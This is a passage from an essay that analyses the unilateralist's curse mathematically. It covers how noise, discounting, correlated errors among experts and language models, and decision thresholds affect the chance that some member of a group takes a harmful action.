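Now suppose that initiatives of this kind are usually bad, with m = −1 and τ = 1. She acts only if x is greater than σ². When the true value is −1, this takes an error greater than 1 + σ². Dividing by σ to express it in standard deviations gives

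p = 1 − Φ(σ + 1/σ).

The sum σ + 1/σ is smallest when σ is 1, and it is the same for σ = 0.5 as for σ = 2. Her chance of acting wrongly therefore rises with noise at first, and then falls:

| Noise (σ) | Naive actor, V* = −1 | Discounting actor, V* = −1 | Discounting actor, V* = +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

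Her typical error grows in proportion to σ, but the estimate she needs before she will act grows in proportion to σ². When σ is large, she therefore rarely sees an estimate high enough to outweigh her doubts. With five such actors, the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead is 3.1%, 10.9% and 3.1% at noise levels of 0.5, 1 and 2. For five naive actors, the chances are 10.9%, 57.8% and 84.2%.

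As the last column shows, she also turns down most initiatives worth +1 when the noise is 2. Noise still leaves her worse off overall, since an actor with a precise estimate could always add noise to it if that helped. She loses by missing opportunities rather than by taking harmful actions.

All this depends on the prior being pessimistic. If its mean is zero, discounting shrinks every estimate towards zero without changing its sign, so she makes the same decisions as a naive actor. If its mean is +1, noise makes her reckless. At σ = 2 she would go ahead with an initiative worth −1 about 93% of the time, because she would give her evidence much less weight than her optimistic prior.

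### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proposed the same kind of discounting as a remedy for the disappointment that comes from picking the best-looking of several options. The size of that disappointment depends on how large the real differences are relative to the noise, as does the chance of action in the model.

For three options with evenly spaced true values, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations when the values are all equal, 0.54 when neighboring values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader noticed that the original figures fell much too quickly as the gap widened.

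A naive lone actor who goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 believes on average that it is worth about +0.5 when the noise is 1, and +1.3 when the noise is 2. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse it describes lies in the inflated expectation, and that the choice itself may be good. That is true when all the options are equally uncertain and have the same prior, because discounting then shrinks every estimate alike and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the actor in this model chooses between acting and doing nothing, which has a known value of zero, so discounting can change her choice by moving an initiative's estimated value from above zero to below it.

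*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that discounting removes the average disappointment. If an actor's prior is right, the initiatives for which her best guess is +0.2 are worth +0.2 on average, since that is what a best guess means, and choosing to act on them doesn't change that average. She will still undertake some harmful initiatives, but others will turn out better than she expected. Discounting corrects only for her own error. An actor in a group has a further reason for doubt if the others have not acted, so she needs an even higher threshold for acting.

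The proof also assumes that her prior matches the real distribution of initiatives, and the same article notes that people's priors are usually too broad. If the actor in the table thinks the standard deviation of true values is 2 when it is really 1, her chance of going ahead at a noise of 2 rises from 0.6% to 15.9%.

Ben-Haim doubts that decision-makers can find the right distributions. He suggests asking how large an error a decision could tolerate. For a single initiative, this means dividing the estimated value by the standard deviation of the actor's errors and acting only if the ratio is large enough. If an actor requires a ratio of at least 2 and her errors are normally distributed, she has at most a 2.3% chance of going ahead with a harmful initiative, however large the standard deviation is. She needs to know that standard deviation but doesn't need a prior.

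When errors are heavy-tailed, a higher estimate can imply a lower best guess of the true value. Take the same prior, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and noise of 1. With normal errors, an estimate of +3 implies a best guess of +1, and an estimate of +6 implies +2.5. With Student's t errors and three degrees of freedom, +3 implies about +0.3, but +6 implies about −0.4, because +6 is so far from what the actor had reason to expect that a large error is the more likely explanation. Under these assumptions, she should act on an estimate of +3 but not on one of +6, at least until she has checked it.

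The hardest requirement to meet may be knowing one's own noise. Suppose the four careful scientists and the one with a noise of 3 all have the pessimistic prior. If each scientist knows their own noise, the unreliable one publishes a discovery worth −1 only 0.04% of the time, less often than any of his colleagues, and the group's risk falls from 42.5% to 2.5%. But if he thinks he is as careful as the others, he discounts his estimate far too little and publishes 34% of the time, and the group's risk is 35%.

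## What changes when actors share their errors

So far, each actor's error has been independent of the others'. But if all five scientists have read a paper that understates how easily the virus spreads, they will all underestimate the danger. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note that real actors' information is unlikely to be independent.

### Splitting the error in two

The simplest way to model this is to divide each actor's error into a shared part and a private part:

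d = σ(√ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × e).

The shared part, c, is the same for every actor. Each actor also has a private part, e, which is independent of everyone else's. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the standard deviation of the whole error at σ and make the correlation between any two actors' errors equal to ρ. So ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, also assume equal correlation between every pair of errors when they study averages of economists' forecasts.

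Unlike a bias, the shared part averages out to zero over many initiatives, because it is positive for some and negative for others.

To find the chance of action, first suppose that c is known. The actors then differ only in their private errors, which are independent, so the earlier formula applies. Writing k for |V*|/σ, an actor wrongly goes ahead if her private error e is greater than (k − √ρ × c)/√(1 − ρ). All N actors refrain with probability

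Φ((k − √ρ × c)/√(1 − ρ))^N.

The chance of action is 1 minus the average of this quantity over all the values c might take, weighted by how likely each one is:

P = 1 − ∫ Φ((k − √ρ × c)/√(1 − ρ))^N φ(c) dc,

where φ is the normal density. The integral has no simple closed form, but a computer evaluates it instantly.

In the usual example, five scientists each decide whether to publish a discovery with a true value of −1. Here their errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. If the shared error is zero, each scientist has a 7.9% chance of favouring publication, and the chance that at least one publishes is 34%. If the shared error is one standard deviation above zero (c = +1), these figures rise to 34% and 87%. If it is one standard deviation below zero (c = −1), they fall to 0.8% and 4%. Averaged over all values of c, the chance that at least one publishes is 41.4%,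 compared with 57.8% for independent errors.

The *effective number of actors* is the number of independent actors who would produce the same chance of action as the group that shares errors. If each actor acts with probability p, n independent actors all refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the effective number is ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p), where P is the chance that at least one member of the group acts. For the five scientists it is 3.1. The table gives the chance of action for an initiative worth −1, with the effective number in brackets.

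| Error correlation (ρ) | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57.8% (5) | 96.8% (20) | over 99.9% (100) |
| 0.2 | 51.1% (4.1) | 85.2% (11.0) | 98.6% (24.9) |
| 0.5 | 41.4% (3.1) | 65.4% (6.1) | 84.3% (10.7) |
| 0.8 | 30.5% (2.1) | 42.9% (3.2) | 55.2% (4.7) |
| 1 | 15.9% (1) | 15.9% (1) | 15.9% (1) |

Correlated errors reduce the effective number of actors by a larger share in larger groups. At ρ = 0.5, the reduction is about two fifths for five actors and almost nine tenths for a hundred.

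### Why more correlation always means less action

The chance of action falls at every step down the table as errors become more correlated, and this holds in general for normal errors. The proof uses Slepian's inequality, which David Slepian published in 1962. It compares two groups of normally distributed errors with the same means and standard deviations. If every pair of errors in the first group is at least as correlated as the matching pair in the second, then the errors in the first group are at least as likely to all stay below any given level. When that level is the size of the harm, nobody acts if all the errors stay below it, so more correlation makes it likelier that everyone refrains. The inequality doesn't require all pairs to be equally correlated, so it also covers a group in which two members share a supervisor and the others have never met.

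Slepian's inequality can fail when errors aren't normal, but a weaker result holds for any distribution. If the actors are independent once the shared part of their errors is fixed, the chance that at least one acts is no higher than it would be with no shared part. Suppose that on half of all occasions each of two actors refrains with probability 95%, and on the other half with probability 73%. Each refrains 84% of the time overall. Both refrain 71.8% of the time, the average of the two squares, while two independent actors who each refrain 84% of the time would both refrain 70.6% of the time. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the same holds for the higher powers that apply with more actors.

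When actors share part of their error, P rises more slowly as N grows, but it still tends to 1 unless ρ is exactly 1. However pessimistic the shared part c is, each actor has some chance of a private error large enough to outweigh it, and a large enough group will almost certainly include an actor who makes one. That group may have to be very large. When c is −2 and ρ is 0.5, an actor judging a discovery whose true value is −1 has only a 0.03% chance of favouring publication, so it takes about 2,200 actors to make publication as likely as not. Averaged over c, at least one of a thousand actors at ρ = 0.5 publishes 95.8% of the time, about the same as for 18 independent actors.

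Shared errors also give much less protection against very harmful initiatives. At a true value of −3 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is 0.61%, hardly less than the 0.67% for independent errors. Five actors are then equivalent to 4.5 independent ones, and twenty to 14. This is because very large normal errors seldom coincide, even when ordinary ones often do. If one scientist wrongly favours a discovery worth −1, each colleague has a 39% chance of doing so too, compared with only 6% for a discovery worth −3. The effective number of actors therefore depends on how harmful the initiative is, and a group that behaves like three independent people over mildly bad ideas may behave like five over terrible ones.

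I would not expect this to hold where the largest errors have a common source.

If all the actors rely on the same plausible but wrong assumption, like the one behind the German laboratory's value for the gravitational constant, they may all make the same enormous mistake. The effective number could then be close to one for the worst initiatives too.

The chance of action also depends on how correlation is distributed within the group, not just on its average. Suppose twenty scientists work in four laboratories of five, with complete agreement inside each laboratory and independent errors between them. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.21. If it were spread evenly, the chance of action on an initiative worth −1 would be close to the 85% in the table. But the group is equivalent to four independent judges, so the chance is 49.9%. Adding one person with independent errors to a group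 of twenty who always agree raises the chance from 15.9% to 29.2%.

### Missed opportunities

When actors share their errors, they are more likely to all refrain, which is a loss if the initiative is good. A single misleading paper can persuade the whole group not to act, whereas actors with independent errors almost never all reject a good initiative. The table compares the two kinds of mistake for five actors.

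| Error correlation (ρ) | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth +1 is missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 51.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

At ρ = 1 the bias towards action disappears, and the group makes both mistakes as often as one person would. In this example the gain is larger than the loss at every step, but that depends on good and bad initiatives being equally common and equally important.

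### What pooling can still achieve

If the five scientists share their estimates and act on the average, the private errors partly cancel but the shared error stays. The variance of the average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first doesn't. At ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.77 with five scientists, and it never falls below 0.71 however many join. With five scientists, the average is wrongly positive for a discovery worth −1 about 9.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% if their errors are independent. With twenty the figure is 8.4%, and with an unlimited number it is 7.9%. A majority vote among the five goes wrong 10.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for independent errors. Pooling is still far better than letting anyone act alone, which goes wrong 41.4% of the time, but asking more colleagues soon makes little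 difference.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. When all pairs are equally correlated, setting the variance above equal to σ²/n gives

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a million estimates are worth less than two independent ones.

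This n is different from the effective number of actors. At ρ = 0.5, twenty actors are equivalent to 1.9 independent estimates when they pool what they know, but to 6.1 independent actors when any of them can act alone. The number of independent estimates has a ceiling because averaging doesn't remove the shared error, whereas the effective number of actors can grow without limit because one large private error is enough to set off the initiative.

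### Agreement as evidence

Shared errors also mean that an actor can learn less from the others' agreement. Suppose that a discovery is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and that all five scientists favour publication. If their errors are independent, such unanimous support is about 4,200 times as likely for a good discovery as for a bad one, so the risk that they are all wrong is about 0.02%. At ρ = 0.5, unanimous support is about 39 times as likely for a good discovery, and the risk is 2.5%. The agreement of all five is then only slightly stronger evidence than the agreement of two scientists with independent errors.

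Shared errors also make disagreement weaker evidence. Suppose D favours publication and learns that his four colleagues don't. With independent errors, the odds are 149 to 1 that the discovery is harmful. At ρ = 0.5 they are about 6 to 1, because the same thing may have misled all four colleagues. D should still keep quiet, but he has about a 14% chance of being right, compared with less than 1% if the errors were independent.

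The forum post *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* makes this point against a simple reading of the curse. If 90% of a population take their opinion on a topic from one guru, counting supporters would make any action he approves look multilateral, even if the other 10%, who follow many different teachers, all agreed that he was wrong. The post cites a practice of the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock, which gives more weight to agreement among people who usually disagree. The arithmetic above supports this practice, although applying it requires knowing how people's errors have been correlated in the past.

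### Measurements of human experts

Measuring ρ requires several judgments from the same people on questions whose answers later become known. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used data from 28 expert panels run by the Delft University of Technology, each of which included test questions with known answers. For each question, they recorded only whether each expert's central estimate was too high or too low, then correlated these records between experts.

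The average correlation among eight experts on how material disperses in the atmosphere was about 0.55. On eight of the 23 test questions, all eight experts guessed too high or all eight guessed too low.

All the estimates were too low in those eight cases and too high in two more. For five property managers forecasting office rents in Dutch cities, the average correlation was 0.32.

Kallen and Cooke rejected independence in about half of the panels, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But the other panels mostly had few test questions, which makes dependence hard to detect. Among the ten tested panels with more than twenty questions, they rejected independence in all but the panel of property managers.

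Stock analysts seem to share even more of their errors. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud compared forecasts of company earnings between 1987 and 2004 with actual earnings. About eleven analysts followed a typical American company. The error of their average forecast was three to ten times as large as the spread among their forecasts. In the shared-error model, a ratio of three implies a ρ of about 0.90, and a ratio of ten implies 0.99.

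Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that analysts copy one another, but the ratio alone doesn't establish that. Analysts who never spoke would also err together if they used the same public information and something unforeseeable then happened to the company. Whether such bad luck counts as shared error in the unilateralist's curse depends on how an initiative's true value is defined. If it means how well the initiative eventually turns out, bad luck counts. If it means the value that a perfect judge would have assigned on the evidence available at the time, bad luck doesn't count, and forecasting studies overstate ρ.

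There is no single figure for human judgment. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that agreement between experts differs widely from one field to another.

### Measurements of language models

Language models are easier to study because researchers can ask them all the same thousands of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% of the time on the second, where it would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

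These percentages show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They aren't values of ρ, because they don't show how often both models err on the same question, and an actor in the curse has only one way to be wrong about a harmful initiative. The same limit applies to the figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That benchmark does show the effect of shared errors on pooling, since a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

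Two studies of models as judges come closer to measuring the formula's input because they correlate the models' errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

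Kohli's counts also give an effective number of actors. All nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items, so at least one erred on 71%. If their errors had been independent, at least one would have erred on about 97%. If a single wrong verdict were enough to cause harm, the nine judges would be as dangerous as 3.1 independent ones. This is again higher than their effective number as voters.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. The average error correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, and 0.56 among the leading models GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07, so adding small models to a panel of leading ones doubled the number of independent votes. This helps when the panel votes,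 but if any one model could act alone, adding less accurate models with different errors would create more ways to go wrong.

Correlations between right-or-wrong marks understate ρ because a mark shows only whether an error crossed a threshold, not how large it was. At ρ = 0.5, for example, the scientists' yes-or-no mistakes about a discovery worth −1 have a correlation of only 0.28. The table converts the reported figures to the model's scale, assuming normally distributed errors. The conversion for Kallen and Cooke's panels also assumes that experts err equally often in each direction, which is only roughly true.

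| Judges | Reported correlation | Approximate ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight dispersion experts (Kallen and Cooke) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Five property managers (Kallen and Cooke) | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Ten judges from small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.85 |

None of these judges was weighing an initiative's whole effect on the common good. Judging that effect involves more speculation and leaves more room for private error, so ρ may well be lower than for questions with definite answers. Even within the table's range, the chance of action depends heavily on ρ. With twenty actors and an initiative worth −1, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 halves that chance, from 85% to 43%.

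Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that closely resembles the curse. Twenty firms each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant got no interview only if all twenty firms passed them over, just as an action is avoided in the unilateralist's curse model only if every actor refrains. If the rankings had been random and independent, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none, which is about the rate expected from five or six independent firms. Some of this agreement was legitimate, though, because some applicants were unsuited to the job.

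People who consult the same models might share the models' errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models forecast 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. (Unforeseeable outcomes inflate this figure, as they do for stock analysts. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.) On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT, he found that human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but no more than the general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so the result is weak evidence about people who rely on a model more heavily. If five laboratories took the same assistant's advice and their error correlation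 rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance that one of them released a discovery worth −1 would fall from 51% to 31%, while the chance that all five held back one worth +1 would rise from 0.2% to 5.3%.

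## What changes when actors demand more than a positive estimate

An actor can't do much about how far her errors overlap with other people's, but she can decide how good an initiative must look before she acts. Under the naive rule, any positive estimate is enough. Suppose instead that every actor sets a *bar*, T, and acts only on an estimate above it. She then goes ahead if V* + d is greater than T, so her error has to exceed T − V*. With independent errors, the chance of action becomes

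P = 1 − F(T − V*)^N.

Under the naive rule, the threshold T is 0. Raising T by one unit has the same effect as lowering every actor's estimate by one unit. With σ = 1 and T = 1, a discovery worth −1 gets out 10.9% of the time with five scientists, 36.9% with twenty and 90% with a hundred.

A fixed bar therefore stops working once the group is large enough. The bar has to be 0.83 for five actors, 1.38 for twenty and 1.92 for a hundred to keep the chance that anyone acts at 15.9%, the same as for a single naive actor. It rises slowly because the highest error in the group grows slowly with group size.

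Requiring an estimate above some positive bar protects more against worse initiatives. With a hundred actors and a true value of −3, raising the bar from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that anyone acts from 12.6% to 0.3%.

The benefit of a higher bar also depends on everyone keeping to it. If four of the five scientists use a bar of 1 and the fifth follows the naive rule, a discovery worth −1 is published 23.3% of the time. The other four could lower that risk by being stricter, but not below 15.9%, because the fifth would still publish that often even if they never did.

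### Penalties and rewards

An actor may have a bar without ever having thought about the curse. If acting costs her something personally, such as a fine or her job, she will want the initiative to look good enough to justify the cost. A cost that she weighs as heavily as one unit of the common good works as a bar of 1. (Costs that fall on society are different. They already count in the initiative's true value.)

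Legal liability is a weaker deterrent than it looks because it usually applies only when something goes wrong. A naive actor with a positive estimate expects no harm and therefore no penalty, so liability only affects someone who knows that she could be wrong. Suppose an actor had no view about the initiative before she made her estimate, and the estimate's noise has a standard deviation of 1. At an estimate of +1, she sees a 15.9% chance that the initiative is harmful. A penalty of 6.3 units for harm then lowers her expected payoff by one unit, which is just enough to stop her. To raise the estimate she needs before acting to 1.92, the threshold for a hundred actors, the penalty must be about 70 units.

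Such a penalty also deters good initiatives, even though it applies only to bad ones. The actor decides based on her estimate, and she can't tell whether an estimate of +0.8 comes from a good initiative or a bad one.

Penalties also work worst on the people the model describes. An actor who cares only about the common good gives almost no weight to her own fine, so the most selfless member of the group will act on the lowest estimate of the action's value.

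Rewards for acting push the bar below zero. Bostrom and colleagues point out that science now awards honours and prizes for originality and for being first. If the credit for a discovery is worth half a unit to each of five scientists, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will release a discovery worth −1. Pressure to conform raises the bar. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scholars in past ages may have been far too deferential to authority, in which case their bar was already high and the curse may have done some good by offsetting it.

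### The price in missed opportunities

A higher bar stops more bad initiatives but also more good ones. For five actors with σ = 1:

| Bar | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth +0.5 is missed | Initiative worth +1 is missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 29.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| 1.5 | 3.1% | 42.2% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 70.8% | 42.2% |

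Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 halves the risk from the harmful initiative, and the group still almost never misses the one worth +1. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowers the risk by 2.4 percentage points but causes the group to miss the initiative worth +1 another 26% of the time, so it is worthwhile only if harmful initiatives are much more common or much more important than good ones.

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* lists people who did a lot of good by acting alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. They presume that most people with access to the papers opposed a leak, so he would have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imagined vote among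 them. They also warn that history may make acting alone look better than it was, because people remember successes more readily than failures.

Cases like those of Semmelweis and Tubman count less against a bar than against a vote. A vote stops anyone who is outnumbered, even if she is sure she is right. A bar stops people who are only slightly in favour, and Semmelweis and Tubman seem to have been more strongly in favour than that. Even with a bar of 2, there is only a 0.01% chance that none of five actors would go ahead with an initiative worth +3. The good initiatives lost to a bar are mostly of modest value, and lists of such cases seldom include them.

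### The best bar

Bostrom and colleagues worked out the best bar for a case in which both the prior and the errors are normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Good and harmful initiatives are then equally common. If everyone uses the bar T, an initiative contributes on average

∫ v φ(v) [1 − Φ(T − v)^N] dv,

which is each possible true value v, multiplied by how common it is and by the chance that somebody acts on it. The best bar makes this as large as possible.

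To find it, consider raising the bar by a tiny amount. This changes the outcome only if the highest estimate in the group was just above the old bar and is now just below the new one. The initiative then no longer goes ahead. If such borderline initiatives are worth more than zero on average, raising the bar was a mistake. If they are worth less than zero, it should go higher still. At the best bar their average value is exactly zero:

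∫ v φ(v) φ(T − v) Φ(T − v)^(N−1) dv = 0.

The factor φ(T − v) stands for one actor's estimate being exactly at the bar, and Φ(T − v)^(N−1) for all the others being below it. So an actor whose estimate is exactly at the bar should work out the initiative's expected value given her own estimate and the fact that everyone else's is lower. The bar is in the right place if that value is zero.

For two actors, the best bar is 0.54. An actor with an estimate of 0.54 first halves it to 0.27, because her prior and her evidence are equally informative. Her decision matters only if the other actor's estimate is below 0.54, so she assumes that it is, which lowers her best guess by another 0.27, to zero. For four actors, the best bar is 1.

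Bostrom and colleagues give the bars for two and four actors. The table adds other group sizes, along with the average highest error.

| Actors | Best bar | Average highest error | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth +1 is missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 9% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 4% | 1% |
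| 100 | 2.49 | 2.51 | 2% | 0.1% |

The best bar is always close to the average highest error, because an initiative worth nothing typically produces a highest estimate of about that size, and only a higher estimate suggests that the initiative is good. When good and bad initiatives are equally common, actors can use the average highest error as a rule of thumb for the bar.

With the best bar, both kinds of mistake become rarer as the group grows, whereas under the naive rule more actors meant more harm. Twenty people who use this bar do much better than one person, even without communicating. Each additional actor is another chance for somebody to notice that an initiative is very good, and the bar prevents most mistaken positive estimates from leading to action.

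The same threshold applies with the sign reversed when any one member can block an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution. If they all judged resolutions by the common good, and the assumptions above held, a member should veto a resolution only when its estimate of the resolution's value is below −1.13. In practice, national interests explain some of the vetoes.

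### What an actor has to know

According to Bostrom and colleagues, this calculation requires every actor to know the prior and the distribution of the errors, and to know that the errors are independent and that the others are using the same strategy. The formula also depends on the number of actors. Mistakes about any of these can lead to much worse outcomes.

If five actors set their bar at 1.13 without realising that fifteen others could also act, and the fifteen use the same bar, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 28% of the time. If all twenty used the right bar for twenty actors, it would go ahead 4% of the time. If there are only five actors but they use the bar for twenty, they miss an initiative worth +1 about 33% of the time, compared with 5% using the bar for five.

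If the prior has a mean of −1 instead of 0, the best bar for five actors rises from 1.13 to about 1.6. With the prior mean at 0, the best bar falls to about 0.8 if the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If all five always make the same error, it falls to zero, the same as for one person.

The other actors' strategy makes the biggest difference. If D's four colleagues follow the naive rule, their silence means that all four have negative estimates, and D should publish only if his own is above 3.3. If they use the best common bar, their silence means only that their estimates are below 1.13, and D can publish if his own is above that. If they never publish, their silence gives him no information, and any positive estimate is enough. An actor therefore can't work out his bar without knowing how his colleagues make decisions, however much he knows about the initiative.

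Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this method may typically be infeasible in practice. Real actors have different priors, overlapping information, limited ability to calculate and only a rough idea of how many others could act. They rarely have a numerical estimate of an initiative's value. They may also deceive themselves about how well they allow for their own fallibility.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful, arguing that actors don't need identical priors to see that they should be more cautious, and that many people, or at least some firms, already reason this way. Experiments have tested whether they do. An actor can benefit from a bar without knowing its exact value. Five actors who guess a bar of 0.5 instead of 1.13 still halve the chance that a discovery worth −1 gets out.

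If actors can't set even a rough bar, Bostrom and colleagues describe a norm that needs none of this information, under which the tallest person able to act decides alone whether to do so. This reduces the group to one naive actor, who wrongly acts 15.9% of the time when the true value is −1 and wrongly refrains equally often when it is +1. Five people using the best bar would make mistakes about half as often on harmful initiatives and about a third as often on good ones. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the norm is unlikely to catch on, and it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment.

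### Why nobody gains by departing from the best bar

Armstrong proved in 2012 that if actors have the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate, the best strategy for them all to share is a *Nash equilibrium*. This means that when everyone else follows it, no single actor can improve the expected result by doing something else. Under these conditions, an actor who wants only what is best for the group has no reason to abandon the bar that works best when everyone uses it.

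The proof rests on the fact that nothing happens unless somebody acts. The chance that nobody acts is a product with one factor for each actor. As long as the others don't change what they do, the group's expected result is therefore a linear function of one actor's probabilities of acting, so doubling a change in them exactly doubles its effect. Because the actors are interchangeable, a small change by one of five actors has, to a first approximation, the same effect as a change a fifth as big by all five. If the common strategy is already the best one, the small change by all five can't help, so the change by one can't either. By linearity, a big change by one actor can't help either.

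So actors who satisfy the conditions need no enforcement to keep to the best bar, but they must all work out the same one. The theorem compares only strategies that everybody shares, and Armstrong thinks it plausible that a group could do better by giving its members different roles. An equilibrium can also be terrible. If all five scientists publish everything regardless of their estimates, none of them can improve matters by keeping quiet, since the other four will publish anyway.

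### When the evidence is only yes or no

Bostrom and colleagues mention a case in which each actor sees either a green light, which suggests that the initiative is good, or a red one, which suggests that it is bad. The light is right 75% of the time. Every green light is equally strong evidence, so an actor can't hold out for a stronger signal. She can become more cautious only by acting on some green lights and not others.

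*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works this out for its fifteen scientists, whose impressions are 75% reliable, again treating good and harmful papers as equally likely and the two mistakes as equally bad. A scientist with a favourable impression starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of publishing. If her fourteen colleagues follow the naive rule and stay silent, the odds become about 1.6 million to 1 against, so she should keep quiet whatever her own impression. But if her colleagues reason the same way, they also keep quiet whatever their impressions. She then learns nothing from their silence, so she should trust her own impression and publish.

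The way out of this circle is to publish with a certain probability, a, after a favourable impression. A silent colleague is then only weak evidence against the paper, because she may have liked it and held back. The right value of a makes the fourteen silences exactly cancel the scientist's own impression:

3 × [(1 − 0.75a)/(1 − 0.25a)]^14 = 1.

The solution is about 14.5%. Each silence multiplies the odds by 0.92, and fourteen of them reduce 3 to 1 to even odds.

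At this probability, the group publishes 42.6% of harmful papers, compared with 98.7% under the naive rule. It fails to publish 17.7% of good papers, which would almost never happen under the naive rule. Overall, it makes the wrong decision on about 30% of papers, down from 49%.

One scientist deciding alone would be wrong only 25% of the time. Fifteen people using their best common strategy therefore do worse than they would by naming one of them to decide, which bears out Armstrong's remark about different roles. With normal errors and the best bar, the group did better than one person deciding alone.

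Armstrong also showed that an equilibrium of this kind is weak. With even odds, a scientist who has a favourable impression does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so she has no particular reason to stick to 14.5%. If one scientist always publishes when her impression is favourable, harmful papers appear more often (55%) but the group misses fewer good ones (5%), so the overall error rate stays at 30%. If two do so, the error rate rises to 33%, and if all fifteen do, the group is following the naive rule again.

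### Large groups

The formulas in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* come from research on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any one juror can then force an acquittal, just as any one scientist can publish, so an acquittal corresponds to action and a conviction to everyone refraining. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the risk of convicting an innocent person may increase with the size of the jury.

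Adding scientists doesn't solve the problem either. As the group grows, each scientist publishes less often after a favourable impression, but the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper settles at 42.3%, and the chance of missing a good one at 19.2%. A favourable impression is only three times as common for a good paper as for a harmful one, so the average number of people who publish is also three times as high for a good paper. In a very large group, it is about 1.65 for a good paper and 0.55 for a harmful one. Being more cautious lowers both numbers, which prevents some harmful papers but loses more good ones. More reliable scientists would help. If impressions are 90% reliable, the ratio is nine to one and the two error rates settle at 24% and 8%.

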